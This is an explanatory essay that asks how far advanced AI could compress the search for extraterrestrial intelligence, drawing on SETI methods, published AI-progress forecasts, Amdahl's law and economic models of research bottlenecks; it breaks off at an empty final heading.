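# How far advanced AI could shorten decades-long scientific searches

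## What a scientific search consists of and what compressing it means

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find technosignatures, which are observable evidence of technology that humans did not make. Astronomers have looked for them since 1960, mostly with radio telescopes, and have confirmed none. Several forecasters now expect very capable AI to fit decades of scientific work into a few years. SETI offers a fairly concrete way to examine that claim, by asking how many years of work a superintelligence would save if it had all of SETI's data and the use of its telescopes.

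A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. The wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom excludes the scientific community as a whole, because it is not an intellect and does many things worse than a single person. The definition concerns only intellect, so meeting it does not give a system more telescopes or observing time.

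Compressing a research programme means getting its results in less calendar time than it would have taken without AI. The compression factor is the calendar time without AI divided by the calendar time with it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which implies a factor of about ten. If a programme would have taken T years without AI and the factor is C, the saving is T − T/C years. A thirty-year programme takes three years at a factor of ten, which saves 27 years; raising the factor to a hundred saves only 2.7 more. T has to be estimated because nobody runs the same programme both with and without AI, and it is unclear what there is to estimate when a search has no known end.

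### The stages of a search

Astronomers who search for technosignatures choose what to look for, build or borrow an instrument, observe, filter the data, check the remaining candidates, observe those again, and revise the method. They then repeat the process, often without returning to the telescope, because they can run a new method on old recordings.

Project Ozma, the astronomer Frank Drake's 1960 search, already had nearly all of this. The SETI community generally regards it as the first SETI search, according to *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024). Drake chose two Sun-like stars about eleven light-years away, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, and a frequency near 1,420 megahertz, at which hydrogen between the stars emits radio waves. *A Reminiscence of Project Ozma* (Drake, 1979) gives a practical reason for the frequency: the same receiver could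 serve ordinary research on hydrogen, so no one could complain of waste. Drake used the new 85-foot dish at Green Bank, West Virginia, and a company lent the amplifier. According to Shostak's *Project Ozma*, the search cost about $2,000 and ran six hours a day from April to July, with a single channel 100 hertz wide sweeping across 400 kilohertz. At Drake's tuning rate of 100 hertz a minute, one sweep took about 67 hours.

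On the first day, minutes after Drake's team turned the telescope to Epsilon Eridani, the chart recorder began to go off scale eight times a second. The signal vanished when they moved the telescope off the star, but it did not return when they moved it back. They could not tell whether a transmitter near the star or one on Earth had gone quiet. About ten days later the pulses came back, and this time a small horn antenna sticking out of the control-room window picked them up just as strongly, so the source was human, probably a passing aircraft. Drake admits that nobody had planned what to do if a clear signal arrived. The team also did not get a second look at the two stars when the search ended, because other astronomers needed the telescope.

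### Spectrograms and the ON/OFF test

Drake's recorder drew a single wiggling line. Today's searches mostly use spectrograms, which plot received radio power by frequency and time. The classic target is a narrowband signal, which occupies only a few hertz, because no known natural source produces anything so narrow. It appears on a spectrogram as a thin line. The line should slant because the rotation of the Earth and of the transmitter's planet slowly changes the received frequency, an effect astronomers call drift. But interference from satellites, radar and the telescope's own electronics also produces enormous numbers of thin lines, some of them slanted.

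The main defence against human radio interference is a formal version of what Drake's team did on the first day. Enriquez, Siemion and colleagues (2017), in *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*, pointed the Green Bank Telescope at a star (an ON scan), then at another part of the sky (an OFF scan), for five minutes each, and repeated the pair until they had three scans of each kind. A strong transmitter on the ground leaks into the receiver wherever the telescope points, so it should show up in both the ON and OFF scans, while a signal from the star should appear only in the ON scans.

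One signal that passed came from the direction of the star HIP 4436. It was near 1,381 megahertz, drifted by about half a hertz per second, and appeared in all three ON scans and in none of the OFF scans. Another, from the direction of HIP 65352, got through the software, but the astronomers rejected it after looking at the spectrogram because the line was also in the OFF scans, just below the strength at which the program would have flagged it.

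The HIP 4436 signal was also rejected after passing the filter. It was one of a group of eight clustered around a frequency often used for air-traffic radar, and the group's lines drifted at many different rates at once. Across the whole survey of 692 stars, the program flagged nearly 29 million features, or hits. Eleven passed the automatic filters and became candidates, which need a closer look, and the astronomers attributed all eleven to human technology. Croft (2026) explains in *The Robots are Coming* that the largest searches contain hundreds of millions of interfering signals, so some will pass the filter by chance.

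Some telescopes can now compare signals on and off the target without moving. In *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026), astronomers at the Allen Telescope Array in California pointed one beam at the target and another away from it at the same time. This removes the ambiguity that Drake's team faced when a signal stopped just as they moved the dish. The astronomers also found no signal that came only from the sky.

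Checking a candidate can take far longer than finding it. On 29 April 2019 the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded a narrowband signal while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal seemed to disappear when the telescope pointed elsewhere. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the follow-up. Astronomers observed the star again on three days in November 2020 and saw nothing at that frequency. They tried once more from 29 April 2021, the second anniversary of the detection, with the same equipment, local time and sequence of scans, and again saw nothing. Meanwhile, a search of other recordings had found dozens of similar signals at frequencies related to those of common electronic clocks, which showed that the original signal was interference. A better search program could have found these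 lookalikes sooner. It could not have shortened the wait for the anniversary, but an earlier verdict might have made the second round of observing unnecessary.

MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, report that the checking procedure devised for the episode became the standard for later candidates. They conclude that such procedures must exist before an interesting signal arrives. Drake had noticed the lack of them in 1960. Astronomers applied similar checks in the *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026). Seven signals appeared only in the beam pointed at the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS, but the astronomers rejected them all because the frequencies matched combinations of the instrument's own clock signals and the drift did not match the object's motion.

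All of this work depends on the choice made at the start, which in a narrowband search is how fast a signal's frequency may drift. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) lists recent searches with limits of 2, 4, 8.86 and 50 hertz per second, and sets its own at 10. It cites an estimate that a limit of 44 would take in 99% of potential signals. Most of these searches would therefore miss a signal drifting at 30 hertz per second, however well their later stages worked.

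A search can also look for the wrong kind of signal. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026), astronomers used an existing sky survey to look for the faint, broad radio glow that a civilisation's many transmitters might together produce, instead of a narrow tone. This introduced a new source of confusion, since active stars and distant galaxies also glow at radio frequencies. *Methodological Synergies between Technosignature and UHE Neutrino Searches* (2026) describes an odder case, in which physicists looking for the brief radio flashes of very energetic neutrinos routinely delete steady narrow tones from their data as contamination, even though SETI has traditionally looked for exactly that form of signal.

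### Faster work, wider coverage and discovery

"Saving years" can mean doing the same work faster, covering more ground in a given time, or finding the thing sought. Forecasts often conflate these, but a SETI search can go faster or cover more ground without finding a signal.

Project Ozma is a rare case in which the first can almost be measured. Drake wrote that by 1979 the Arecibo telescope and a receiver with 1,008 channels could repeat the entire search, and do it better, in less than a second. The original search took two months of observing, or about five million seconds, so better instruments had sped up the observing more than five-million-fold in 19 years, with essentially no AI. But the team had needed about thirteen months to get from the first suggestion, in late winter 1959, to the first observation, so instant observing would have cut the whole project only from roughly sixteen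 months to thirteen.

Astronomers used the extra speed to cover more of the search volume rather than to repeat Ozma. The search volume is the full range of directions, frequencies, times, strengths and signal shapes that a search would have to cover. Enriquez and colleagues observed 692 stars across 660 megahertz of usable spectrum in about eight months. Measured as stars multiplied by bandwidth, ignoring sensitivity, that is about 570,000 times what Drake covered. They concluded that fewer than about 0.1% of star systems within 163 light-years have a transmitter of the type they looked for. An AI could deliver a limit like that sooner, and the compression factor would be well defined.

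Discovery depends on something that no searcher controls. Suppose that exactly one signal of the chosen kind exists in the search volume with probability p, and otherwise none, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere in that volume. Suppose also that astronomers have covered a fraction c of the volume, and that their program has a recall of r, meaning that it finds a share r of the signals present in the data. The probability that they have found the signal is then

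p × c × r.

Better AI can raise r and help raise c sooner. It can change p only by suggesting a different kind of signal to look for. If p were 1%, a flawless search of the entire volume would still have a 99% chance of finding nothing. If it found nothing, the time to discovery would be infinite with or without the AI, so the compression factor for the discovery would be undefined, even if the AI had done a century of searching in a decade.

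The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody has a good figure to replace it. Enriquez and colleagues thought it equally likely that the galaxy holds thousands of civilisations or that humans are alone in it. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, accept that astronomers do not know when they will find extraterrestrial life, "nor even if", and recommend designing searches so that other sciences benefit in the meantime. That makes the years saved easier to count, because some of a search's results then don't depend on finding extraterrestrial life.

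### Why SETI is a useful test, and an unusual one

SETI suits the question because so much of it is already the kind of work that AI does. Breakthrough Listen, the $100 million programme that began in 2015, held about 31 petabytes of data in March 2026, according to MacMahon and Czech. Researchers have applied machine learning to archived recordings, to live telescope data and to the grouping of interference, and Croft describes early trials in which language models inspect candidates. With this much data and automation, SETI is a likely place for AI to compress a search, if it can do so anywhere. SETI also has no confirmed detection yet, so no one can work backwards from a famous success to the years that AI supposedly saved.

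No one has ever found the signals that SETI looks for, and they may be rare. Painter, Croft and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Technosignature Search in the Breakthrough Listen Green Bank Telescope Archive*, call this the most fundamental difficulty. It means that a program that learns from examples has no confirmed example to learn from. Apart from a few stand-ins, such as transmissions from the Voyager spacecraft, researchers have to make their own. In an injection test, they add artificial signals to real data and count how many the program recovers. This measures recall, but only for the kinds of signal researchers thought to inject.

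A search for something known to exist goes differently. FRB 121102 is a source of repeated fast radio bursts, which are very short flashes of radio waves from space. Croft recounts how Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to look for its pulses in existing recordings from the Green Bank Telescope and found 72 that earlier searches had missed. They already knew that the source existed (p was 1, in the terms used above) and roughly what its pulses looked like, so they knew what to train the network to find and could recognise a success.

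## The forecasts and the reasoning behind them

The best-known forecasts of faster research are about biology, technology in general, and AI research itself. They were not made with SETI in mind, so whether they apply to it depends on what each one covers and what would have to happen before research sped up.

### Biology and technology in general

In October 2024, Amodei forecast that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition is less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

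Amodei's factor of ten is his guess at how much more often many more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology, and he thinks the true figure could be higher. In his view, more than half of progress in the field comes from about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

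Amodei is open to AI producing 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of it producing 100 years of progress in one. Both imply a compression factor of at least 100, so his doubt is about the short span. Experiments take time, and even very clever researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times. If those repetitions took at least five years, no AI could compress a century of work by more than a factor of 20, though it could compress a thousand years of work by a factor of 200.

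He has since repeated the forecast in a narrower form. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for another year or two, so by his own definition the forecast period had not yet begun. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which counts from the present and so makes the forecast slightly earlier. In November, he promised an end to cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade in a video for Anthropic's stock market flotation, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026).

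In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse predicted that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development "into years or months". More specifically, they claim that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that developers keep scaling AI up and do not agree to slow down. This forecast is an average over all fields. They point out that it could come true with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. It could also come true without shortening a search for alien signals.

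### AI research

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same computing power. He estimated that this progress had been equivalent to roughly tripling computing power each year, so a decade of it would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase. He focused on AI research because people can do it entirely on computers, without laboratories or robots. He expected dramatic advances in other sciences "within years" but did not estimate how much faster they would progress.

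The most detailed numbers come from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. They assumed that a "superhuman coder" would exist in March 2027 and that developers would not increase the computing power used for training. A superhuman coder is an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. Their progress multiplier is the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI that equal one week with it, so it is a compression factor for AI software alone.

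| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
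| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The middle estimates add up to about 118 years of work for humans, compared with 13 months with AI, a speedup of roughly 110 times. But estimates for the last step range from a couple of years to a million, and the date of superintelligence ranges from 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement and was highly uncertain, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. They published a new model at the end of that month.

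Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but they put the multiplier for research as a whole at only about 5. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job is limited in how much it can speed up the whole.

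### From more effort to more discovery

These forecasts rest on much the same argument. Once AI matches human researchers, developers can copy it and run it faster, so total research effort grows far more quickly than before. More effort produces more discoveries, even if each extra researcher adds less than the last.

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human researchers within two decades and might do so in much less than one. They pointed to a test of PhD-level science questions on which AI had gone in 18 months from little better than guessing to beating experts. AI has improved a great deal since. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists achievements that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language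 in under two weeks. These results make the first step of the argument much easier to accept for mathematics and programming, but they are weaker evidence about sciences that depend on instruments.

The second step is fairly uncontroversial. Training a scientist takes years, but a company can copy a trained model, along with everything in its memory, as many times as its computers allow. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computers available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, and that these would soon work at 100 times human speed, finishing a year's work in less than four days.

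MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends allow the number of AI systems doing research to grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI effort grows about 600 times as fast. This faster growth adds little to total research effort while AI's share is small, but soon after AI contributes as much as humans do, it accounts for nearly all of the total.

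Returns to research effort diminish because easier discoveries come first, leaving harder ones for later, and because researchers working at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse included both effects in their model and estimated that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double every year.

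A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose later advances take more effort than earlier ones, but any given advance takes the same total effort however many people share it. If effort grows by 4% a year, the total over a century is about 1,260 times the first year's effort. Fitting that total into ten years would require effort to grow about 850-fold over that decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more growth than this. In their conservative scenario, training runs can't get any larger by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade. They calculate that this would produce over 300 years of progress, and the simple calculation gives about 316. (They later give the conservative figure as ten billion, but fivefold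 growth for ten years comes to about ten million.) In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over a decade.

The result holds even if researchers greatly hinder one another. If a hundredfold increase in researchers raised their output only tenfold, a century of progress in a decade would require effort to grow about 25,000-fold, and the conservative scenario would still produce some 220 years of progress. History also gives little reason to think that harder problems will absorb all the extra effort. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful as fast as they expect, the number of AI researchers could grow 18-fold in little more than a year.

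The weaker assumption is that research is held back by a lack of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that experiments and equipment will hold AI back, and allow for this by raising the required growth in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. But they simply assume the extra factor of ten, and more thinking does not always make up for missing equipment, such as when a question can be settled only with a telescope that does not exist.

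They reply that AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the most useful experiments. It could also reanalyse existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and give people a strong reason to invest in more equipment. Most of this could help SETI too, which has a large archive and could plan its observations much better. Simulation would help less, because astronomers can use simulated signals to test a search program but not to find out whether anyone is transmitting.

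Aschenbrenner assumed much lower returns and much more effort. He assumed that a million times as much research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times faster, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share limited computing power for experiments. He argued that they could use it at least ten times as effectively by avoiding bugs, running only informative experiments and predicting many results in advance. The most compelling objection he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. One possible answer is that academics have too little computing power, in which case millions of automated researchers could have the same problem.

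Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse, and Aschenbrenner all give figures near a tenfold speedup. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei guessed the figure, MacAskill and Moorhouse chose it and asked how much effort reaching it would take, and Aschenbrenner offered it as a cautious minimum.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to think about the limits. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Similarly, he suggests asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and about what holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful.

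The limiting factors he names are the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. Most of these affect biology. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials, which also involve bureaucracy, can take years. Even large datasets often fail to isolate the effect a researcher wants to measure.

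Amodei expects AI to work around many of these limits in time. It might develop a test on cells that replaces an animal experiment, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. He therefore expects the other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so later, although AI will not be able to get around the laws of physics.

Critics reply that Amodei underrates systems far beyond human level. They argue that he forecasts a world with millions of AIs somewhat better than the best scientists, when another 5 to 10 years of progress would produce AIs that are radically smarter, faster and more numerous. Such systems could build robots or new manufacturing technology that would remove many of the delays he treats as fixed. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI probably will help to build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because the returns to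 intelligence diminish. His forecast also depends partly on what people will tolerate, since he thinks the pace he describes is close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

The critics are right that a forecast for powerful AI does not settle what a superintelligence could do. But their own way of speeding up experiments depends on factories and robots, which also take time to build. Neither side can say how much time, since nobody has seen a superintelligence at work.

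Superintelligence may also arrive late or not at all. Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop AI progress beyond human level. Developers may run out of good training data. They may be unable to keep increasing the money, chips and energy they put into AI. Current types of neural network may not be enough, and AI research may become harder as the easy ideas run out. AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, a problem the researchers call the abstraction barrier. People may lack good ways to evaluate systems that are better than they are. Finally, governments or companies may slow down deliberately, as Amodei urged in September 2026. The researchers suggest a possible remedy for each problem but leave open how serious each will be.

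Most of these problems affect only when superintelligence arrives, so a forecast that begins with its arrival can ignore them. The abstraction barrier would also affect what superintelligence could discover. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern AI whose training text contained only pre-Newtonian science would work out general relativity. They add that AI may come up with new laws of physics at digital speed, but that confirming them takes as long as the experiments do.

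Their definition of superintelligence is also more demanding than Bostrom's. It requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. Such a system would, by definition, speed up purely intellectual work tenfold. How much it would shorten a programme that also needs observations is an open question.

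### What SETI researchers expect

In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025), a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, sets out some of the largest hopes for AI in SETI. He expects AI to adjust observations as they happen, follow up interesting signals automatically, and model the natural universe so well that anything artificial stands out. He thinks the most transformative development may be search algorithms that improve themselves and do not share human assumptions about what aliens would do. A superintelligence might also simulate how a civilisation's technology changes, to suggest what to look for. If the abstraction barrier is real, it would be a particular problem for this programme, because an AI that can only recombine human concepts would inherit the assumptions Garrett wants to escape.

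Garrett does not estimate how much time any of this would save. His main argument is in fact a reason to expect fewer detections. He assumes that a civilisation is detectable only while its technology lies between a minimum level, K_min, at which its signals are strong enough to notice, and a maximum, K_max, beyond which humans would not recognise them. If its technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the detectable period is

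τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α.

Garrett takes K_max to be a million times K_min, which makes the logarithm about 14. If technology doubles every five years, α is about 0.14 per year and the civilisation is detectable for a period τ of about 100 years. If AI pushes α to 1 or more, which means doubling every eight months or faster, τ falls below about 20 years. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, Garrett estimates the number of detectable civilisations as about 0.01 × τ. That gives one civilisation when τ is 100 years and an average of 0.2 when it is 20.

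So AI might speed up the search while making success less likely. AI built by humans would raise the coverage c and the recall r, defined earlier, while the AI of other civilisations would lower p, the probability that there is a signal to find. However, the growth rates are guesses, and Garrett accepts that automatic beacons could keep transmitting for thousands of years after their builders moved on to other technology. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) presents the same model and recommends using AI to look for anomalies, again without estimating the time saved.

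Croft concludes that, with AI helping, the chances of success "have never been better". He gives no date, and the claim is modest, since the chances should improve in any year in which astronomers cover more of the search volume or develop better methods. More interestingly, he suggests that Breakthrough Listen's archive may already contain a real signal that the right algorithm could find. If so, AI could bring the discovery forward by as many years as humans would have needed to write that algorithm, and new observations would be needed only to confirm it. The discovery would then resemble that of CRISPR's uses, which biologists recognized decades after they first knew about CRISPR itself.

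Expectations are also high for "agentic observatories", in which an AI system turns a scientist's request into a series of observing and analysis steps. *Things That Go Beep in the Night* (Porter, 2026), a post on the chip company NVIDIA's blog, quotes Andrew Siemion, who leads Breakthrough Listen. He says that what these observatories find may have more in common with the observatories than with the humans who built them. This prediction is about the nature of aliens rather than the speed of the search.

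Porter claims that AI agents "compress what would take humans weeks or years into hours". Cutting even one year to a few hours would be a more than thousandfold speedup, but the claim concerns tasks such as steering and calibrating the telescope, correcting errors in the data and plotting the results. Porter gives no measurements to support it, and NVIDIA sells the hardware involved. Croft describes the systems as prototypes.

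Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many years a superintelligence would cut from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 2004 the astronomer Seth Shostak predicted when a detection would come, but he based that prediction on faster computers. The idea that superintelligence would save SETI decades therefore comes from applying the general forecasts to SETI.

Amodei's reasoning suggests that these forecasts will apply to some parts of SETI better than to others. He infers high returns to intelligence in biology from the fact that the same people keep making the important discoveries. If discoveries came from random search, he notes, lengthy experiments might be the limiting factor. In SETI, designing a better algorithm for existing recordings takes skill, so a superintelligence could plausibly do it much faster than humans. But pointing a telescope at one star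 after another, with no idea which might have a transmitter, is much closer to random search.

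## Why speeding up one stage may not shorten the whole

Amdahl's law, which explains why much faster coding would speed up AI research by much less, takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a programme takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share p of it s times faster. That share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

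However large s becomes, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

In a hypothetical 30-year search, astronomers spend 18 years building instruments and observing, then 8 years analysing the data, then 4 years checking candidates. An AI that analyses data 1,000 times faster would finish the analysis in about three days, but the search would still take 22 years.

| What AI speeds up | Length of the search | Compression factor |
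|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 years | 1 |
| Analysis, 10 times | 22.8 years | 1.32 |
| Analysis, 1,000 times | 22.0 years | 1.36 |
| Analysis and checking, 1,000 times | 18.0 years | 1.67 |
| The same, plus building and observing, 6 times | 3.0 years | 10 |

Making the analysis ten times faster saves 7.2 years, but making it a hundred times faster again saves only 0.8 years more. The whole search can shrink tenfold, to three years, only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took less than a tenth of the original time, and here building and observing alone took 60%.

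### When stages overlap

Astronomers usually start the analysis before the last observation. Suppose the 18 years consist of 6 for building and 12 for observing, and astronomers work on each month's data while the telescope records the next month's. Spread over 144 months of observing, the 8 years of analysis come to about 20 days for each month's data, and the checking to another 10. The search then ends about a month after the last observation, so it takes little more than 18 years even without AI. Analysing the data 1,000 times faster would end the search about 20 days sooner.

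When stages overlap like this, the slowest one determines how long they take together. If a month's data took two months to analyse, recordings would pile up and the search would last about 30 years. Doubling the speed of the analysis would then save almost 12 years. Any further speedup would save a month at most, because the telescope would have become the bottleneck. So the value of faster analysis depends much more on whether there is a backlog than on how fast the AI is.

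### Copies, speed and waiting

Analyzing recordings is easy to divide because the analysis of one rarely depends on the analysis of another, so a thousand copies of an AI could each take a thousandth of the data. Developing a new search method is harder to divide because each attempt builds on lessons from the last. Working in parallel also leads to duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes." *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of AI research. An AI that thinks faster can help here even when more copies do not, because it finishes the same sequence of steps sooner.

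Running more copies of an AI, or making it think faster, does not shorten the time spent waiting for something to happen. For example, astronomers have to watch a star for about ten years to find out whether it sends a signal once every ten years.

A supplement to *AI 2027* forecast that superintelligence would make AI software research 2,000 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this is possible only if the work that isn't sped up takes less than 1/2,000 of the original time, or about one hour in a working year. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that this is implausible. AI research also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

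The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that couldn't help carry out experiments, which took up half of researchers' time, but was far better than people at choosing them. If the chosen experiments were good enough, research could still go more than twice as fast. The critic accepted that better choices could make up for some slow tasks, but not that they could make up for every slow task in a long list. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no better than people at ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up at most a hundredfold.

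A commenter replied that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition at least as good as the best humans at the whole job, and runs about 30 times faster. Even if it were only as good as people at those ten activities, it would finish them 30 times faster, which raises the limit on the overall speedup from 100 to 3,000. The critic conceded that the Amdahl's law argument had rested mainly on misunderstanding what the milestones included. The commenter still thought the forecast speedups were too high and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious bottleneck.

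The commenter's argument is convincing for purely intellectual work, since with a superintelligence no intellectual task would hold up the others. But in the thirty-year search, most of the time spent building and observing goes to physical work.

### Complements and weak links

Amdahl's law takes the amount of work in each stage as fixed. Economists ask how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. A simple version of their answer is

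Y = (0.5/C + 0.5/E)^(−1),

where Y is research output, C is cognitive labour (thinking, by people or AI) and E is experimental capacity, all equal to 1 today. If E stays fixed, ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82 and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998. Unlimited thinking can only double it. To raise output tenfold, experimental capacity would have to grow at least fivefold.

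This is a special case of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The model also lets a laboratory reallocate its budget. If half the money had gone on thinking and thinking became free, the laboratory could spend it all on experiments. That would double E, and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Astronomers could also shift their spending, but a telescope takes years to build.

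The strictness of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Below one, they are complements, so a fixed amount of either limits output. Above one, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The elasticity in the formula above is one half.

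Much of the disagreement between the forecasters and the sceptics is about the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and equipment. In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse used an elasticity of one, which sets no ceiling on the gains from adding cognitive labour alone. They gave cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because about 70% of US research spending goes on labour. On those assumptions, a thousand times as much thinking with the same equipment multiplies research effort by about 126, before any penalty for duplication. If the elasticity is one half and the weights are unchanged, it multiplies research effort by only 3.3. Spending shares can't settle which elasticity is right, because they show how much research relies on labour now, not how much it would gain from a thousand times more.

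Charles Jones, another economist, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share p of costs. Output grows by a factor of

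(1/(1 − p))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is less than one. When σ is one half, this is the same as Amdahl's ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the third of the US economy that they attribute to cognitive labour. Automating all of that labour with infinite productivity would multiply output by just under 1.2 if σ were 0.3, by 1.5 if it were 0.5, and by more than 3 if it were 0.75. In the thirty-year search, if analysis took the same share of the costs as it does of the time, instant analysis would multiply output by 1.14, 1.36 or 2.5 for the same values of σ.

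They use 0.3 as their main estimate, based on studies of how readily capital replaces labour in the wider economy, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies do not measure how readily thinking replaces experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come closer to measuring this, although only for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

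In one study, the estimate of how easily thinking can substitute for computing power depends on how an experiment is defined. Counting raw computing power gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The elasticity falls to about zero, making them almost perfect complements, when the measure is experiments close to the size of the largest current models. The cost of each of these experiments rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly, even though computing power became much cheaper.

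Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which particularly undermines the second estimate. The evidence is therefore compatible with either a strict ceiling or almost no ceiling, even in the field that economists have studied most closely.

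### AI as a ranking tool

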